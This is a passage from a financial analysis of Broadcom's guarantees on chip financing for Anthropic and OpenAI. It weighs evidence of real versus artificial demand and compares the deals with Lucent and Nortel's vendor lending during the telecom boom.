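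Lenders can also point to the chips as collateral, though this argument is weaker for Jalapeño than for Anthropic's TPUs. Even for the TPUs, Cape Fear Advisors found no company filing that stated a resale value.

The most persuasive reply is that customers want more computing power than developers can supply. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic says that "customer demand exceeds available compute" and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. Revenue would not have grown so much faster than costs if Broadcom's credit had only paid for unwanted chips.

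Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and that roughly 80% of it came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. These sales to enterprises don't need a guarantee from Broadcom.

But the same customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, compared with $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. It is offering large customers lower prices in exchange for multi-year contracts with minimum payments. It also expects its growth to slow and warns that it may have to cut prices.

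Existing revenue is therefore good evidence of demand for the chips Anthropic already has, but weaker evidence of demand for 10 more gigawatts in 2028. Developers have to order chips well before they know what customers will buy, and a guarantee lets them order more despite that uncertainty.

Some of Anthropic's money also comes from two other suppliers, Google and Amazon, which have agreed to invest on terms linked to Anthropic's revenue or to the delivery of computing capacity. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic can use these investments to pay rent, although they are not revenue. A fall in sales could therefore reduce both Anthropic's income and its access to Google's money.

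### The comparison with Lucent and Nortel

Critics often compare these deals with equipment makers' lending during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. New phone and internet companies were borrowing heavily to build networks in the United States, and equipment makers lent them money to buy equipment. Lucent, a former division of AT&T, had promised customers about $8 billion of financing by September 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue.

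Lucent's best-known borrower was Winstar, which offered businesses wireless connections to phone and data networks. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion, although Winstar's revenue was below $1 billion a year. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more.

Winstar's bankruptcy led to a court case with unusually clear evidence of artificial demand. In 2009 a US appeals court upheld findings that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need so that Lucent could report higher revenue. The court also upheld an order for Lucent to return about $188 million to Winstar's creditors.

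Lucent's annual reports show revenue from its continuing businesses falling from about $29 billion in fiscal 2000 to $12 billion in fiscal 2002. That drop was about twice the total financing it had promised. Revenue also fell at Nortel, a Canadian rival that financed its customers too, from about $30 billion in 2000 to less than $11 billion in 2002. Vendor financing was only one cause of these declines. Established phone companies also cut their spending, and carriers had built far more capacity than they could sell.

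Like Lucent's customers, Broadcom's lose money, and one slump could hurt all of them. Broadcom's guarantees are larger relative to its sales than Lucent's were. Those on the Anthropic deals could reach $72.5 billion, or 63% of the AI revenue Broadcom forecasts for fiscal 2027, although including its other businesses would lower the ratio.

The AI companies are much stronger customers than the telecom carriers were. Anthropic's half-year revenue was more than 16 times what Winstar earned in a full year, and OpenAI's sales are roughly similar to Anthropic's. Telecom carriers often built networks in the hope of finding customers, while Anthropic lacks the capacity to serve its existing ones.

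Outside lenders also provide most of the cash for Broadcom's deals, whereas Lucent lent much of the money itself. Broadcom therefore gets paid when it delivers the chips, and the lenders have a reason to examine the customer before they lend. Some banks nearly withdrew in October, which suggests that this scrutiny has some effect. But outside money protects Broadcom less than it seems to, because a guarantee returns much of the risk to the company. The notes are more like Lucent's loans, since Broadcom itself would have to wait for payment.

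AI developers are worse off than the telecom companies in one respect. Optical fibre laid in 2000 could still carry traffic many years later, so new owners could wait for demand to recover. A chip installed in 2027, however, may be worth little by 2032, even if it has barely been used.

### Signs of healthy or artificial demand

Because the guarantees appear in both a healthy boom and an artificial one, their size alone cannot settle the argument. Some other facts could.

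| What to check | Healthy financing | Artificial demand | OpenAI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the chips | They run paid work soon after delivery | They sit in warehouses or idle data centres | Too early to tell |
| Source of the rent | Sales to outside customers | New loans or suppliers' money | Sales of about $50 billion a year, but large losses |
| Debt without a guarantee | Investors buy it at a tolerable rate | Nobody buys it, or only at a very high rate | No reported offer |
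| The customer's own contribution | It puts in money that it could lose | The seller and lenders carry all the risk | Unknown |
| The seller's terms | They stay the same or tighten as orders grow | They loosen to keep orders growing | Looser than in May if Broadcom guarantees most of the debt alone |

Lucent's sales to Winstar were misleading because Winstar didn't need the equipment, so the best test of Broadcom's sales is probably whether OpenAI uses the chips. Most of OpenAI's chips for 2027 should arrive near the end of that year, so it may not be possible to measure their use well until 2028. Before then, a growing stock of delivered chips without power or buildings would be a warning, particularly if Broadcom kept shipping more. However, construction delays can also cause such a backlog when demand is strong.

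OpenAI charges customers more than the direct cost of serving them, so demand for its services does not come simply from selling computing power below cost. But OpenAI relies on investors to cover its losses, so it could pay the chip rent from current sales only by cutting other spending, such as research.

The change in Broadcom's terms is harder to interpret. If Broadcom guaranteed most of a loan without the help it wanted from Microsoft in May, it would seem to be taking more risk to save a sale. But Jalapeño's test results since then may justify more confidence. Broadcom also supported a smaller share of Anthropic's financing in October than in June, which is a modest sign of discipline.

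The size and interest rate of the unguaranteed debt would provide the earliest useful evidence of whether OpenAI can pay for its chips. If investors bought $9 billion of junior debt at 10% in a $30 billion deal, they would be risking their own money on OpenAI's prospects, and the rate would show that they saw more risk than with Anthropic but were willing to take it. If Broadcom had to guarantee the whole $30 billion, or accepted notes from OpenAI instead of rent, the deal would provide almost no independent evidence that OpenAI could pay.

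A related test is whether Anthropic starts to rely heavily on notes at 9%. It raised more than $100 billion around its listing and has little reason to borrow at that rate while it has that much cash. If it issues many notes anyway, either it is saving cash for something it considers more valuable or its sales are not covering its commitments. Lenders to OpenAI would want to know which, since OpenAI has less cash and larger losses.
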